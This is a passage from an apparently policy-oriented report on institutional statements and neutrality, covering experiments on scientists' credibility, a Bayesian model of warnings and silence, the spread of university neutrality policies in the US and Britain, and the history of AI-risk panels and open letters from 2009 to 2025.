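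Individual scientists can lose credibility in this way too. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, in *Politicized scientists*, analysed the Twitter posts of 98,000 scientists from 2016 to 2022 and found that many expressed political views. They then showed invented academic profiles to 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists. According to the University of Bath, participants in the first round rated each academic's credibility from 1 to 10, as well as their own willingness to read an opinion piece by that person. Scientists who posted nothing political were rated the most credible. The more strongly the others expressed left-wing or right-wing views, the more credibility they lost, especially among readers with opposite views. The loss may be smaller for scientists whose work people already know, because readers who know little else about an academic will give political posts a lot of weight.

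### Statements in an institution's name

Experimenters have paid much less attention to statements about a subject, which are mostly what scientific societies and universities publish. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, came fairly close to testing them, because position statements often serve to tell the public that experts agree. They divided 10,527 people into three groups. One read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Another read this and also that 88 per cent agree that climate change is a crisis. The third read an unrelated message.

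Before the experiment, people underestimated the 97 per cent figure by 12 points on average. Reading the figure corrected their estimates substantially, by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised their own belief that humans cause climate change by only 0.10 standard deviations and their support for public action by a negligible 0.02. People on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates at least as much as others did, apparently because their initial estimates were less accurate.

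Also telling participants that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference to their worry, their support for action or their own belief that it is a crisis. This is discouraging, though not conclusive, for an academy thinking of declaring an emergency over AI. Participants already knew fairly accurately how many scientists saw a climate crisis, and most people probably know less about what scientists think of AI. The samples were also far from representative. Two-thirds of participants had a degree, and the Lebanese sample had only nine people. The researchers measured beliefs about climate, so their results cannot show whether a message reduces trust in its sender.

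An official statement that departs from the evidence can reduce trust in the institution that issues it. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment using a revised statement on vaccines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The news service calls the revised statement "anti-science". People who read it trusted the agency less, and the effect was similar whatever their politics, whereas *Nature*'s endorsement had divided readers by party. Readers of the CDC statement may have been judging whether the agency was right rather than whose side it was on, but the experiment could not establish their reasons.

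Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) ran six studies of institutions more generally, with 5,925 Americans. They found that people trusted institutions less when they saw them as politicised, even when they shared the institution's politics. This suggests that a scientific society would struggle to make up for trust lost among its critics by gaining trust among its supporters.

The best evidence on universities is about what the public wants. In *The role of universities in society*, Belot, Cassar and Ströhlein (2025) asked 2,089 Americans in December 2024 which activities universities should undertake beyond teaching and research. Respondents favoured work on environmental sustainability, health and free speech but thought political engagement inappropriate, though less inappropriate for universities than for corporations. Students seem to agree. In an Inside Higher Ed survey reported by the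 Minnesota Daily, 54 per cent of students disapproved of their university making statements after major political events, and fewer than a quarter wanted them.

Belot and colleagues also had people divide $30 between two unnamed universities after seeing how each ranked on four measures. Respondents gave about $3 more to the university with the better academic ranking. Conservatives gave $2.90 less to the one that ranked higher on diversity, equity and inclusion, while liberals gave it $2.20 more. These differences concern what universities do, and the researchers did not test any statement. They also left "political engagement" for respondents to interpret. People might see a university's warning about AI as political engagement, which they dislike, or as similar to its environmental work, which they support.

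Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read a university's or an academy's warning about AI risk and then rated the institution.

### Trust over the long run

Long-running surveys can show whether trust has changed, but rarely why. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat published the most influential analysis in 2012, using the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community. In 1974 conservatives had more confidence than liberals or moderates, but by 2010 they had the least. The share of conservatives with "a great deal" of confidence fell from about 48 to 35 per cent, most steeply among educated conservatives, while confidence among liberals and moderates changed little.

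Most of the period Gauchat studied came before the physicists called the evidence for warming "incontrovertible" in 2007, and all of it came before the journals' endorsements of 2020. Those statements cannot have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it. A survey taken just before and after the March for Science rallies of April 2017 suggests how. According to Thürmer and colleagues, liberals' opinion of scientists improved over those weeks, while conservatives' opinion worsened. Researchers could not randomly assign people to hear about the marches, so other news may have contributed, but the survey measured reactions to a real event rather than an invented profile.

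The Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, down from 87 per cent in April 2020 but slightly up from 73 per cent in 2023. The figure was 88 per cent for Democrats and 66 per cent for Republicans. Americans were more divided over whether scientists should take an active role in policy debates, with 51 per cent in favour, including 67 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans.

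The party gap also varies by subject. Oncology News' *US public trust in scientists remains high* reports that 94 per cent of very liberal Americans had high trust in what scientists say about cancer, but so did 71 per cent of very conservative ones.

Public confidence has fallen more in universities than in scientists. According to Gallup, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education fell from 57 per cent in 2015 to 36 per cent in 2023 and 2024, then rose to 42 per cent in 2025. Among the doubters Gallup asked in 2024, about four in ten cited political bias or indoctrination, but many also complained about costs and what colleges teach. The recovery followed a wave of neutrality policies, which might have helped. But confidence rose among both Democrats and Republicans while the Trump administration was attacking universities, and some people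 may have rallied to support them.

Outside the United States, trust in scientists often depends less on politics. Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. In most countries the researchers found no convincing link between politics and trust, and in some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries people on the right trusted scientists more. The American pattern therefore does not reliably predict how people elsewhere would react to a statement.

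Cologna and colleagues also asked about scientists' role in public life, and 83 per cent of respondents agreed that scientists should communicate with the public. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate particular policies, and roughly a quarter took no side. These answers suggest more tolerance for advocacy than many scientists expect, but people may approve of advocacy in general and still resent advice they dislike. The survey ran online, so it overrepresented educated people in poorer countries, and cultural differences in how people answer make it risky to rank countries by their scores.

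A 2026 survey found that about 73 per cent of Americans had confidence in the American Medical Association, according to the association's *Survey shows need to rebuild trust in evidence-based health information*. Institutions can apparently recover from even a bad record, such as the association's on tobacco, although most respondents have probably never heard about it.

### Why the results differ

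Kotcher's fictional climate scientist lost almost no credibility by calling for limits on emissions, while *Nature* lost a great deal by endorsing Biden. Zhang attributes the difference to how far each went. The scientist's post recommended a policy on a subject he studied. *Nature* told people how to vote, which involves far more than science and set the journal against everyone on the other side. A warning about AI from computer scientists would be closer to the scientist's post, but it might become partisan. Warnings about the climate also began within one field, and Americans now divide over them by party.

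Whether the speaker is a person or an institution also matters. Readers can treat one outspoken scientist as an exception, and Wilson's posts did not change their opinion of his colleagues. They may take a famous journal to represent science as a whole, which Zhang suggests is one reason trust in American scientists fell too. The same presumably applies to a national academy. But people know an academy by its past work, so it should take more than one statement to change their minds about it, whereas readers had only a biography and a post by which to judge Wilson.

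All these experiments also measured the effect of a single exposure. They overstate the lasting loss of credibility if people soon forget a statement, but understate it if an institution issues one every few months and the losses add up, as they may, until people think of it as a campaign group. No one has followed readers long enough to find out which happens.

People also care about motives. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23 per cent of Americans thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

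Burgess argues in *Toward institutional neutrality in climate change science* that trust in American climate science has fallen partly because its institutions look politicised. He recommends that they take no official position on contested questions of value unrelated to their basic functioning. The experiments support him well on elections. They show small losses of credibility or none for warnings about a danger that an institution's own members study, but nearly all of them tested individuals rather than institutions.

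The experiments also leave out two possible harms. One is a loss of credibility with other scientists. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats credibility among scientists as separate from credibility with the public. A survey of the public would not have predicted the resignations of the physicists Harold Lewis and Ivar Giaever. The other is the harm of staying silent. Experimenters have compared a statement with a milder statement, ordinary teaching and news about a website, but not with an institution's silence while a danger grew.

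### A model of warnings and silence

A simple calculation can illustrate what a warning or a silence ought to convey to a reasonable person. The numbers are invented. Suppose that an academy studies possible dangers and warns the public with probability 0.8 if a danger is grave and 0.1 if it is not. A reader initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular danger is grave. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance after a warning is

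(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47 per cent.

Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be grave, and the academy would warn about 80 of those. It would also warn about 90 of the other 900, so 80 of its 170 warnings would be right.

Now suppose that half the time the academy would warn regardless of the evidence, perhaps because its members like the cause, and the other half it behaves as before. It then warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is grave and 0.55 if it is not. The same warning now raises the reader's estimate to only 15 per cent.

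Silence is also evidence if the academy would have spoken about a real danger. When the careful academy says nothing, the reader's estimate of the probability of danger falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, whereas silence from a body that never speaks leaves it at 10 per cent. The table also includes a restrained body, which warns only in the clearest cases.

| Kind of body | Chance of warning if grave | Chance of warning if not | Reader's estimate after a warning | Reader's estimate after silence |
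|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Warns half the time regardless | 0.9 | 0.55 | 15% | 2% |
| Restrained | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% | 7% |
| Never speaks | 0 | 0 | No warnings | 10% |

The restrained body's warnings are the most persuasive, but it gives no warning of 70 of every 100 grave dangers. Its silence does little harm if readers know that it often stays silent. The worst case is when readers believe a body is careful but it keeps quiet for some other reason, such as fear for its funding, because they would then take its silence as good news. A university can prevent this misunderstanding by publishing a neutrality policy.

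Several warnings should persuade people more than one, but only if the bodies reached their conclusions independently. A second careful academy that reached the same conclusion on its own would raise the reader's estimate from 47 to 88 per cent, while one that merely signed the first academy's text would raise it much less. Joint statements by many academies are therefore weaker evidence than the number of signatories suggests.

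Readers do not know whether an academy is careful, and a warning changes their opinion of that too. Suppose they think it equally likely that the academy is careful or that it warns half the time regardless of the danger. A sceptic who puts the chance of grave danger at 1 per cent will conclude that a warning is probably a false alarm. Careless academies raise many more false alarms than careful ones, so the sceptic's confidence that this one is careful drops from 50 to 16 per cent, while the sceptic's estimate of the chance of grave danger rises only to about 3 per cent. If someone who already put that chance at 90 per cent hears the same warning, their confidence in the academy falls only to 46 per cent.

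Both people have reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs, yet they now disagree about the academy as well as the danger. Zhang found a similar pattern, with a large loss of trust on one side and little change on the other. An academy can limit the loss by showing its evidence, so that sceptics don't have to rely on its reputation alone. A record of past warnings would help too, but to estimate how often an institution raises false alarms, readers would also need to know which dangers it examined and decided not to mention, and institutions seldom publish that information.

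## The spread of neutrality policies, 2023 to 2026

For more than half a century after the Kalven Report, only a handful of universities followed Chicago's example. Between October 2023 and December 2024, about 140 colleges and universities in the United States and Canada adopted some form of neutrality policy. They were reacting to disputes over a war in the Middle East, but their policies cover statements on any public question, including AI.

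### Statements that satisfied nobody

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, which responded by invading Gaza. University presidents had commented on earlier wars and killings, so people on both sides expected them to comment on this one, and many did. Jameel Jaffer, a free-speech lawyer at Columbia University, said that these statements "satisfied no one" and angered students, staff, donors and legislators. The presidents of the University of Pennsylvania and Harvard both resigned within a month of testifying to Congress about antisemitism on campus. In April 2024, three months after Harvard's president, Claudine Gay, resigned, her interim successor set up a working group on official statements.

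In February 2024, FIRE, Heterodox Academy and the Academic Freedom Alliance jointly called on universities to adopt neutrality. Heterodox Academy, a membership body that campaigns for a wider range of opinions on campus, attributes the new policies to this call in its *Institutional Statement Neutrality Database*. The call may have helped, but the same months also brought protest camps, congressional hearings and new state laws. The New York Times, in an article that WebJosh reposted as *More Universities Are Choosing to Stay Neutral on the Biggest Issues*, instead linked the trend to political scrutiny of universities. About two-thirds of the policies date from August 2024 or later, when administrators were preparing for another year of protests. A written policy also let presidents decline requests for statements without appearing to take a side.

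### How many universities have a policy

*The Rising Tide of Statement Neutrality in Higher Education* (Arnold, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that 148 institutions had a neutrality policy by the end of 2024, 144 in the United States and four in Canada. Heterodox Academy staff compiled the count from news reports and information from the organization's members.

The organisation has given both 8 and 24 as the number of institutions that had a policy before the wave. Both figures come from the same list. Eight institutions had a policy before the Hamas attack, and 24 had one by the time of the joint call four months later. Eleven of the 16 that adopted one in between were campuses of public universities in Utah and Tennessee.

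Arnold and colleagues count every campus of a university system separately, so a single decision in Georgia in November 2024 added 26 entries. FIRE's *Adoptions of an Official Position of Institutional Neutrality* counts Georgia once, and had only 41 entries by September 2025. The dates also differ. FIRE dates the University of North Carolina system's policy to July 2023, whereas Heterodox Academy lists the system's 15 universities under June 2024. If Heterodox Academy had used FIRE's date, it would have counted 23 institutions before the attack instead of eight, and the change afterward would look less sudden.

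Heterodox Academy's latest count of institutions with neutrality policies is 157, which The College Fix's *Fewer than 1 in 10 universities have institutional neutrality policies* reported in mid-2025. That is about 6 per cent of the more than 2,600 four-year colleges in the United States. The true figure is now higher, since the University of Florida, for example, adopted a policy in December 2025. The adopters are larger and more prominent than most colleges. The 148 in an earlier count taught roughly 15 per cent of American and Canadian students and included 34 members of the Association of American Universities, nearly half of that group of leading research universities.

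College presidents report many more neutrality policies than either list contains. *What You Might Have Missed in That New Survey of College Presidents* (Barbaro Simovski, 2025) reports that 29 per cent of the 298 presidents surveyed by Inside Higher Ed said their institution had one. Some may have counted an unwritten habit of staying quiet, and the survey included two-year colleges. Of the presidents without a policy, 79 per cent were not considering one, so the spread of these policies may have been closer to its end than campaigners hoped.

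### What the rules allow

The lists combine rules that differ in important ways. The table compares the 1967 model with the policies Harvard adopted in May 2024 and Dartmouth adopted in December 2024.

| | Kalven Report | Harvard | Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | A heavy presumption against official opinions on the issues of the day | No official statements on public matters that do not directly affect the university's core function | "General restraint", with statements issued sparingly |
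| When the institution may speak | When someone threatens its mission or free inquiry | On matters such as admissions, hiring, the curriculum, research funding and academic freedom | Typically when outside events directly affect its relationship with its members |
| Main reason | An official opinion censures the minority | Speaking outside its institutional expertise damages its credibility and discourages dissent | An official opinion may deter people from disagreeing |
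| President and deans | The rule covers the university as a body and does not list offices | The rule covers both, and they should presume that people will take their words as official | The president and a few others speak for the college, and deans for their schools, all with restraint |
| Departments | Not mentioned | The rule covers them, even on their own subject | They may speak on their own subject after a vote |
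| Individual professors | Free to speak | Free to speak | Free to speak |

Harvard's working group did not regard its rule as neutrality. In *Harvard's Institutional Voice*, Sethi quotes the group's co-chairs, who wrote that a university committed to open inquiry and reasoned debate "isn't neutral, and shouldn't be". Their example was affirmative action, the practice of considering race in admissions, which Harvard defended before the Supreme Court several times between 1978 and 2023. The co-chairs thought Harvard was right to do so because admissions are a core function, though this would arguably have broken the Kalven rule. Harvard's rule lets it speak whenever a public matter directly affects its work, which happens more often than a threat to its mission.

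Harvard is strict about official positions on subjects its professors study. In its policy, "expertise" means expertise in running a university. Under Harvard's guidance, the School of Public Health should not officially endorse or oppose a health insurance law, and the economics department should not take a position on tax cuts. Noah Feldman, one of the co-chairs, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the university "doesn't add to the truth" by announcing an official position in science or politics. He is right as far as the evidence goes, since a vote cannot make a finding truer. But people outside the university may still want to know what its experts agree on, and they can't easily learn that from a few thousand individual opinions.

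The guidance still lets heads of departments and research centres write about their own field if they make clear that they are not speaking for their unit. A centre whose ordinary work includes policy advice can still publish recommendations if it bases them on evidence and not on "mere assertions". Hosting a conference does not count as a statement, but signing a petition does, so a dean who signs an open letter might be making an official statement without intending to.

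Dartmouth's trustees unanimously accepted the principles behind its policy, *Institutional Restraint*, which the provost published with a dissenting report by someone on campus. The policy lets departments issue statements on matters within their expertise. A department must first decide which of its members can vote, then hold an anonymous vote and publish how many people voted for and against, abstained or did not vote. It must also inform the provost, add a disclaimer and keep the statement off its homepage. It may not try to influence legislation, so a department that warned of a danger probably could not recommend a law against it.

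Publishing the tally improves on most official statements because readers can see whether a department was nearly unanimous or narrowly split. The American Mathematical Society's resolution on missile defence would have looked less impressive if the figure of 57 per cent had appeared with it. Anonymity may not protect dissenters much in a department of ten, because colleagues can often guess who cast the only vote against.

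Most policies are less specific. According to Arnold and colleagues, 72 per cent explicitly cover university leaders and 51 per cent cover professors speaking in an official capacity, but only 29 per cent mention departments and similar units. Departments at many universities therefore have to guess whether the rule applies to their statements. Investments are another gap. ACTA (2024) welcomed Harvard's rule on statements but complained that the working group had ignored students' demands that Harvard sell its investments in Israel. The Kalven committee was divided over the same kind of dispute.

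### State laws and the federal compact

Some public universities adopted neutrality because state law required it. Arnold and colleagues attribute 27 of the adoptions to such laws in Indiana, Utah and North Carolina. Governing boards took part in 101 decisions at public institutions, and in many states politicians appoint the board. The Kalven committee intended neutrality partly to protect universities from political pressure, so it is odd for legislators to impose it. Legislators can answer that taxpayers should not have to fund official opinions they reject. That is a fair argument for restricting a president's statements, but not for controlling what professors and students say.

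The writers' organisation PEN America is worried about this wider control. In *America's Censored Campuses 2025*, Reid, Friedman and colleagues (2026) counted 21 new laws in 15 states in 2025 that they regard as censoring higher education, more than in any earlier year. Some restrict what professors can teach about race and gender, while others weaken their role in running the university. Reid and colleagues argue that legislators have used appealing ideas such as "viewpoint diversity" as a cover for suppressing some views and promoting others. The count measures political pressure on universities in general, not how much of it came through neutrality rules. Still, professors might distrust a neutrality rule from a legislature that has passed such laws.

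In October 2025 the Trump administration offered nine universities a "compact" that would give them preference for federal money if they accepted certain conditions. According to News Anarchist's *Fewer universities require DEI pledges from faculty candidates* (2026), these included ending diversity programmes, requiring applicants' test scores, limiting foreign students to 15 per cent of undergraduates and pledging institutional neutrality. The neutrality term applied to all employees when they represented the university, except on events that directly affected it. Dartmouth would probably have had to give up its rule for departments.

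Seven of the nine refused: MIT, Brown, Pennsylvania, Southern California, Virginia, Dartmouth and Arizona. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, replied that scientific merit alone should decide who receives research money. Vanderbilt and the University of Texas at Austin neither signed nor refused outright. FIRE's list shows that seven of the nine already had a neutrality policy when the offer arrived, and five of those seven turned it down. Those five evidently objected to other terms, or to the government making any of this a condition of funding, rather than to neutrality itself. Their public refusals were consistent with their own policies, since an attempt to control admissions and hiring is the sort of threat that a mission exception covers.

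The University of Virginia's experience suggests that a neutrality policy offers limited protection. The university adopted one in 2024, but its president, James Ryan, resigned under federal pressure in June 2025 because of a dispute over diversity programmes. Opponents were attacking what the university did, so silence on public issues could not satisfy them. A year later his successor, Scott Beardsley, defended the policy in Times Higher Education's *UVA president* (2026), borrowing the Kalven Report's line that a university should not itself be the critic and saying that neutrality did not weaken the university's commitment to free speech. After Ryan's resignation, readers could hardly tell whether Beardsley was acting out of principle or caution, and any president who defends neutrality under threat faces the same problem.

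### The professors' association and the campaigners

The historian Joan Scott and the law professor Brian Soucek wrote the AAUP's statement on neutrality, published in February 2025 as these pressures were growing. They argued that the term "conceals more than it reveals" (quoted in Quinn 2025, *AAUP*) and that a commitment to neutrality "is not some magic wand that conjures freedom". In their view, universities protect academic freedom by making decisions about neutrality openly, giving professors a share in them and protecting those who disagree.

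Soucek was blunter in The College Fix, calling neutrality policies "thin" because each makes an exception for threats to the university's mission, and universities were facing such threats at the time. He added that a university expresses values whenever it names a building or writes rules for protests. That is true, but it does not follow that the university should also comment on elections and wars, since it can avoid making a statement on a foreign war but cannot avoid naming its buildings.

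FIRE and Heterodox Academy emphasise how institutional statements affect people who disagree with them. Alex Arnold of Heterodox Academy told The College Fix that neutrality lets staff and students form opinions without "social pressure to conform to an institutional stance". At Duke University, 140 professors signed a petition for neutrality in 2025. Two of the organisers described the worry as whether to contradict a policy "my University spokesman says is one we all believe in".

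The two sides differ less in practice than in their slogans. FIRE lists Dartmouth as having adopted neutrality, yet Dartmouth's voting rule for departments has much of what the AAUP asks for: an open procedure, a role for professors and some protection for dissenters. A neutrality law passed by a state legislature has none of these, and on such laws the AAUP has the stronger argument. The word "neutrality" also seems to put people off. In April 2025 the faculty senate of George Washington University considered a resolution rejecting institutional neutrality. Garrison (2025) points out in *George Washington University Must Rethink Institutional Neutrality* that the same resolution stated that institutional statements do not represent the collective view of the faculty, which is a large part of what supporters of neutrality want to establish.

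Not all conservatives support neutrality either. Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars told The College Fix that it is usually necessary but can become "a form of simple laziness". In June 2026, the AAUP's president, Todd Wolfson, debated neutrality with the law professor Jonathan Turley at the University of Wyoming.

### Effects on speech and trust

Supporters expected neutrality to make people on campus speak more freely. There is little evidence on whether it has, and some of it points the other way. Moody (2026), in *Colleges Using Institutional Neutrality to Suppress Speech*, described three cases in which officials cited neutrality or related state laws to restrict students:

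- At Cape Fear Community College in North Carolina, officials demanded the removal of protest slogans, including "No Kings", from the set of a Greek tragedy two hours before opening night.
- At the University of Utah, someone told a student to change an Earth Day flier that mentioned the unequal effects of climate change.
- Pensacola State College in Florida allegedly censored a student magazine that included articles about gay and transgender people.

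Laura Beltz of FIRE objected that neutrality restrains the institution, not its students. She is right about the policies' purpose, but a rule that cautious administrators can easily misread does harm even if nobody intended it. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and state laws against diversity programmes may have worried the officials more than neutrality did.

The evidence in favour is no stronger. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Harvard, Yale and Pennsylvania had moved up from the worst category in FIRE's ratings of speech rules and had also adopted neutrality. The ratings assess written rules, not how freely people talk. The same administrators probably made both changes under the same pressure, so one need not have caused the other.

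The effect of neutrality policies is hard to measure because so much else changed at the same time. *Colleges Adopted 'Systemic Suppression' of Protesters, New Investigation Shows* (Blake, 2026) reports that the ACLU and Amnesty International USA found that officials and universities had reacted excessively to protests after October 2023 and had disproportionately targeted pro-Palestinian students and professors. If students at a neutral university now say less about Gaza, the reason may be fear of the protest rules rather than the neutrality policy. College presidents' assessments are also unreliable. In responses to Inside Higher Ed, 85 per cent rated the climate for open inquiry on their own campus as good or excellent, but only 39 per cent said the same of colleges in general.

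In a 2024 FIRE survey, 66 per cent of professors supported neutrality, but their approval does not show that the policies have an effect. The rise in Americans' confidence in higher education in 2025 is also weak evidence, because Gallup asked about all colleges, most of which had no such policy. State laws in Indiana and Utah allow a better test because they required universities to adopt neutrality whether or not they were already becoming more open. Researchers could compare students' survey answers there, before and after the change, with those of students in neighbouring states, but nobody appears to have done this yet.

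### Britain's universities and their regulator

*Institutional Neutrality*, a survey published in May 2026 by the campaign group Alumni for Free Speech, found that 32 of 175 British universities, or 18 per cent, had a formal public commitment to neutrality. The group searched universities' published codes and policies, so it may have missed some. Among the 24 research universities of the Russell Group, it reported an increase from three to seven in two years. But the earlier figure came from a different organisation's investigation, so part of the increase could reflect a more thorough search.

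The group wants every university to adopt neutrality and plans to use the policies in its free-speech rankings. It rated 27 of the 32 policies "good" or "excellent" and marked down those with exceptions. York St John University says only that it will not "normally" take a position, and Bristol's trustees can expressly authorise one. Falmouth University may speak where necessary to advance its "mission, vision, and values", which the group considered a material flaw. But Falmouth also promises that staff and students can criticise its position without penalty. This directly addresses the fear that official positions silence dissenters, which few of the stricter American policies deal with so plainly.

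British universities have no direct legal duty to be neutral. Universities in England must take reasonably practicable steps to secure free speech, and stronger rules took effect in August 2025. Arif Ahmed, the director for freedom of speech at the Office for Students, England's regulator, said in March 2026 that the regulator saw "a lot of value" in neutrality. He thought political statements might discourage academics from speaking, especially those on short-term contracts. The regulator is encouraging neutrality without requiring it, but universities are likely to listen because it can fine them.

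Alumni for Free Speech calls neutrality necessary to reduce legal risk. Its main examples are the Open University, which lost a discrimination case brought by the criminologist Jo Phoenix, and Sussex University, which the regulator fined £585,000 over a policy on transgender people. A court later overturned the fine. Both disputes were about how a university treated its staff or the rules it set for them. They give universities good reason to protect people with unpopular views, but they are weak evidence that a public statement on an outside issue would bring legal trouble. Advance HE, a charity that advises universities, has written that strict neutrality "is not a statutory or practical requirement", but also warns that strong official positions on inclusion may inhibit people who disagree.

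After a student society at Bangor University refused to host two speakers from Reform UK, senior figures in the party threatened to cut the university's funding. Bangor replied that student societies speak for themselves and that the university was politically neutral. The reply was sensible, but the threat shows that politicians may blame a university for its students' opinions even when it has expressed none of its own.

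Some British academics fear that the policy will become compulsory. Schwartz-Leeper (2026), in *UK universities must resist call for ‘institutional neutrality’*, argued that forcing institutions to be neutral would stifle academic freedom, and pointed to the American government's treatment of universities. In November 2026 universities heard a more basic objection, that they should drop the "mythology" of neutrality. Times Higher Education's *Drop ‘mythology’ of institutional neutrality, universities told* (2026), which covered a debate at King's College, reported that university leaders conceded it was increasingly difficult to disentangle themselves from geopolitics, but said campuses must remain places of open debate. A university can accept both points. Opening a campus abroad or ending a research partnership with a foreign state is a political choice, and the university should be ready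 to defend it in public. It can do so without telling its professors and students what to think of the foreign government.

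## Panels, open letters and society reports on AI risk, 2009 to 2025

Most prominent warnings about AI risk before 2026 came from individuals. Campaign groups usually wrote the text and collected the signatures. Scientific societies convened panels and published principles but rarely adopted a position on whether people might lose control of AI. Their earliest panel advised reassuring the public.

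### A sceptical panel in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, convened a panel on the field's long-term future. The panel was to examine "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future, according to terms of reference published by AAAI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organisers chose partly because of the biologists' conference held there in 1975.

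Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that panel members were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on how to predict and verify what complex systems would do. The subgroup that studied these fears suggested explaining to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer problems. One such problem was that criminals or hostile governments might build computer viruses that could learn. The panel believed nobody had yet done this.

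The chairs acknowledged that their situation was quite unlike that of the biologists in 1975, who had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research. AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing". Scepticism was reasonable in 2009. However, the chairs gave no probabilities and did not describe what evidence would change the panel's mind, so readers could not tell when the advice to reassure people would stop applying.

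Many researchers changed their minds within about five years. In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had thought the warnings alarmist and had seen no great urgency, but reported that a good fraction of the field now felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Both chairs signed warnings in 2023. Selman signed the call for a pause, and Horvitz signed the statement on extinction.

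Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the Stanford project of that name to the AAAI panel. The project publishes an assessment every five years, most recently in November 2026.

### Five open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group founded in 2014, organised four of the five best-known letters.

| Date | Organiser | Main request | Leaders of AI companies who signed |
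|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | DeepMind's three founders and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory |
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Development of AI according to 23 principles | Among others, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | None from the top of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
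| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | The head of the Chinese company Z.ai, but none from the top of the leading American companies |

Company leaders signed when a letter asked for research, principles or attention, and mostly stayed away when it asked them to stop something.

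The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed a conference in Puerto Rico. Its central demand was modest: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter did not mention extinction, though an attached document listed research on keeping control of AI. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. AAAI did not adopt the text, and its magazine printed it under "Letters to the Editor". One clear result followed within days, when Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, gave $10 million for grants to carry out the research, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

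Two years later researchers and others met at Asilomar and kept only those principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covers subjects from privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons. One principle would place systems that improve or copy themselves under "strict safety and control measures", without specifying any. Unlike the biologists' rules of 1975, the principles were too general for a funding agency to enforce. In its 2023 letter the institute repeated the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care, then complained that "this level of planning and management is not happening".

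### The pause and the single sentence

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter received nearly 32,000 signatures, including those of Selman, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

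No leading laboratory announced a pause. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Musk launched his own AI company within months.

The conditions that helped the biologists' 1974 moratorium hold were missing in 2023. Most people who signed the letter were not training the models it covered, and private investors rather than a single public funder paid for the work. The threshold was also unclear, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or how much computing power its training had used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). The complaint was fair, although Altman had an obvious interest in continuing the work.

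The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, avoided such objections by asking for much less. On 30 May it published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* notes that Meta's leaders did not sign.

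The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It is therefore good evidence that many experts took extinction seriously, though weak evidence of how likely they thought it was. The executives' signatures make the warning more believable, because people seldom call their own product a possible cause of extinction. But some critics suspected that companies were exaggerating the power of their technology and distracting people from the harm it was already doing. AAAI's 2025 panel mentioned this suspicion and reasonably doubted whether companies gain much from such a story.

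### The call for a prohibition

The October 2025 signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio and Prince Harry, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. By late 2026 the institute's website listed more than 134,000 signatures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety. But the text uses the word "prohibition", and without strong public support the ban would stay in force even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

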